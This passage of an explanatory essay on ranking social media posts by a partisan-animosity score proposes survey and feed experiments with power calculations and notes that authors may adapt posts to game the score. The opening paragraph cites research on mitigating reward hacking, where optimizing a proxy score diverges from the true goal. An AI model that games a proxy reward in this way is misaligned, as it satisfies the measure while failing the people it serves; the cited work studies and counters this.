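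Authors can still adapt their posts to the score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) offers a partial technical remedy. Its method selects the behaviour that does best in the worst case across every possible score with a given correlation to the true goal. It had better worst-case results than an earlier method in several test environments, but none of them was a social media feed. A platform would also first have to know how well its score correlates with harm. A simpler precaution is to repeat the reader surveys regularly and change the score when it stops predicting their results.

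### A study that the AAPA score could fail

Researchers could test the AAPA score against a toxicity score by including posts on which the two disagree. They would draw 600 political posts from real feeds, 150 in each of four groups: high on both scores, high only on AAPA, high only on toxicity, and low on both. A fifth group of 150 posts on other subjects would serve as a neutral comparison. Twenty thousand Democrats and Republicans, 4,000 for each group of posts, would answer the survey questions for all eight attitudes, read 30 posts drawn at random from their group, and answer the questions again the next day.

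The main result would be the difference between high-AAPA and low-AAPA posts, averaged over the two levels of toxicity. If the unexplained spread is 12 points on every scale and the effects of single posts vary by about 0.05 points, this difference would have a standard error of about 0.23 points. After a correction for testing eight attitudes, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 points. That is realistic for partisan animosity, because estimates from the experiments on X imply that 30 AAPA posts would change warmth by between 0.6 and 2.8 degrees.

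The researchers should say beforehand what result would count against the score, for example corrected intervals that exclude a difference of one point or more on all eight attitudes. Each interval would extend about 0.6 points either side of its estimate, so estimates near zero would meet that condition. The AAPA score would then add nothing worthwhile to toxicity as a predictor of effects on readers, and a platform should use the toxicity score, which is simpler. If high-AAPA posts changed only animosity, and the intervals excluded a one-point difference on the other seven attitudes, the score might still be worth using, but it should be named after animosity. To defend the word "antidemocratic", the researchers would need to find an effect on support for undemocratic practices, partisan violence or undemocratic candidates.

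If the score passed, the next stage would be a feed experiment with about 6,000 people. Half would see an unchanged feed, and half would see a feed with high-scoring posts moved down. Judging by the precision of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, this one could detect a change of about 1.2 degrees in warmth after the same correction. Posts should take equally long to load for both groups. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* ensured this by sending the control group's posts through the same server, which returned them in their original order.

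To learn whether authors adapt, researchers would have to change the ranking for everyone in randomly chosen online communities and tell members about the change. After six months, they would repeat the reading experiment with new posts from those communities and from unchanged ones. If posts from the changed communities scored lower but made readers just as hostile, authors would have learned to get lower scores without becoming less divisive.
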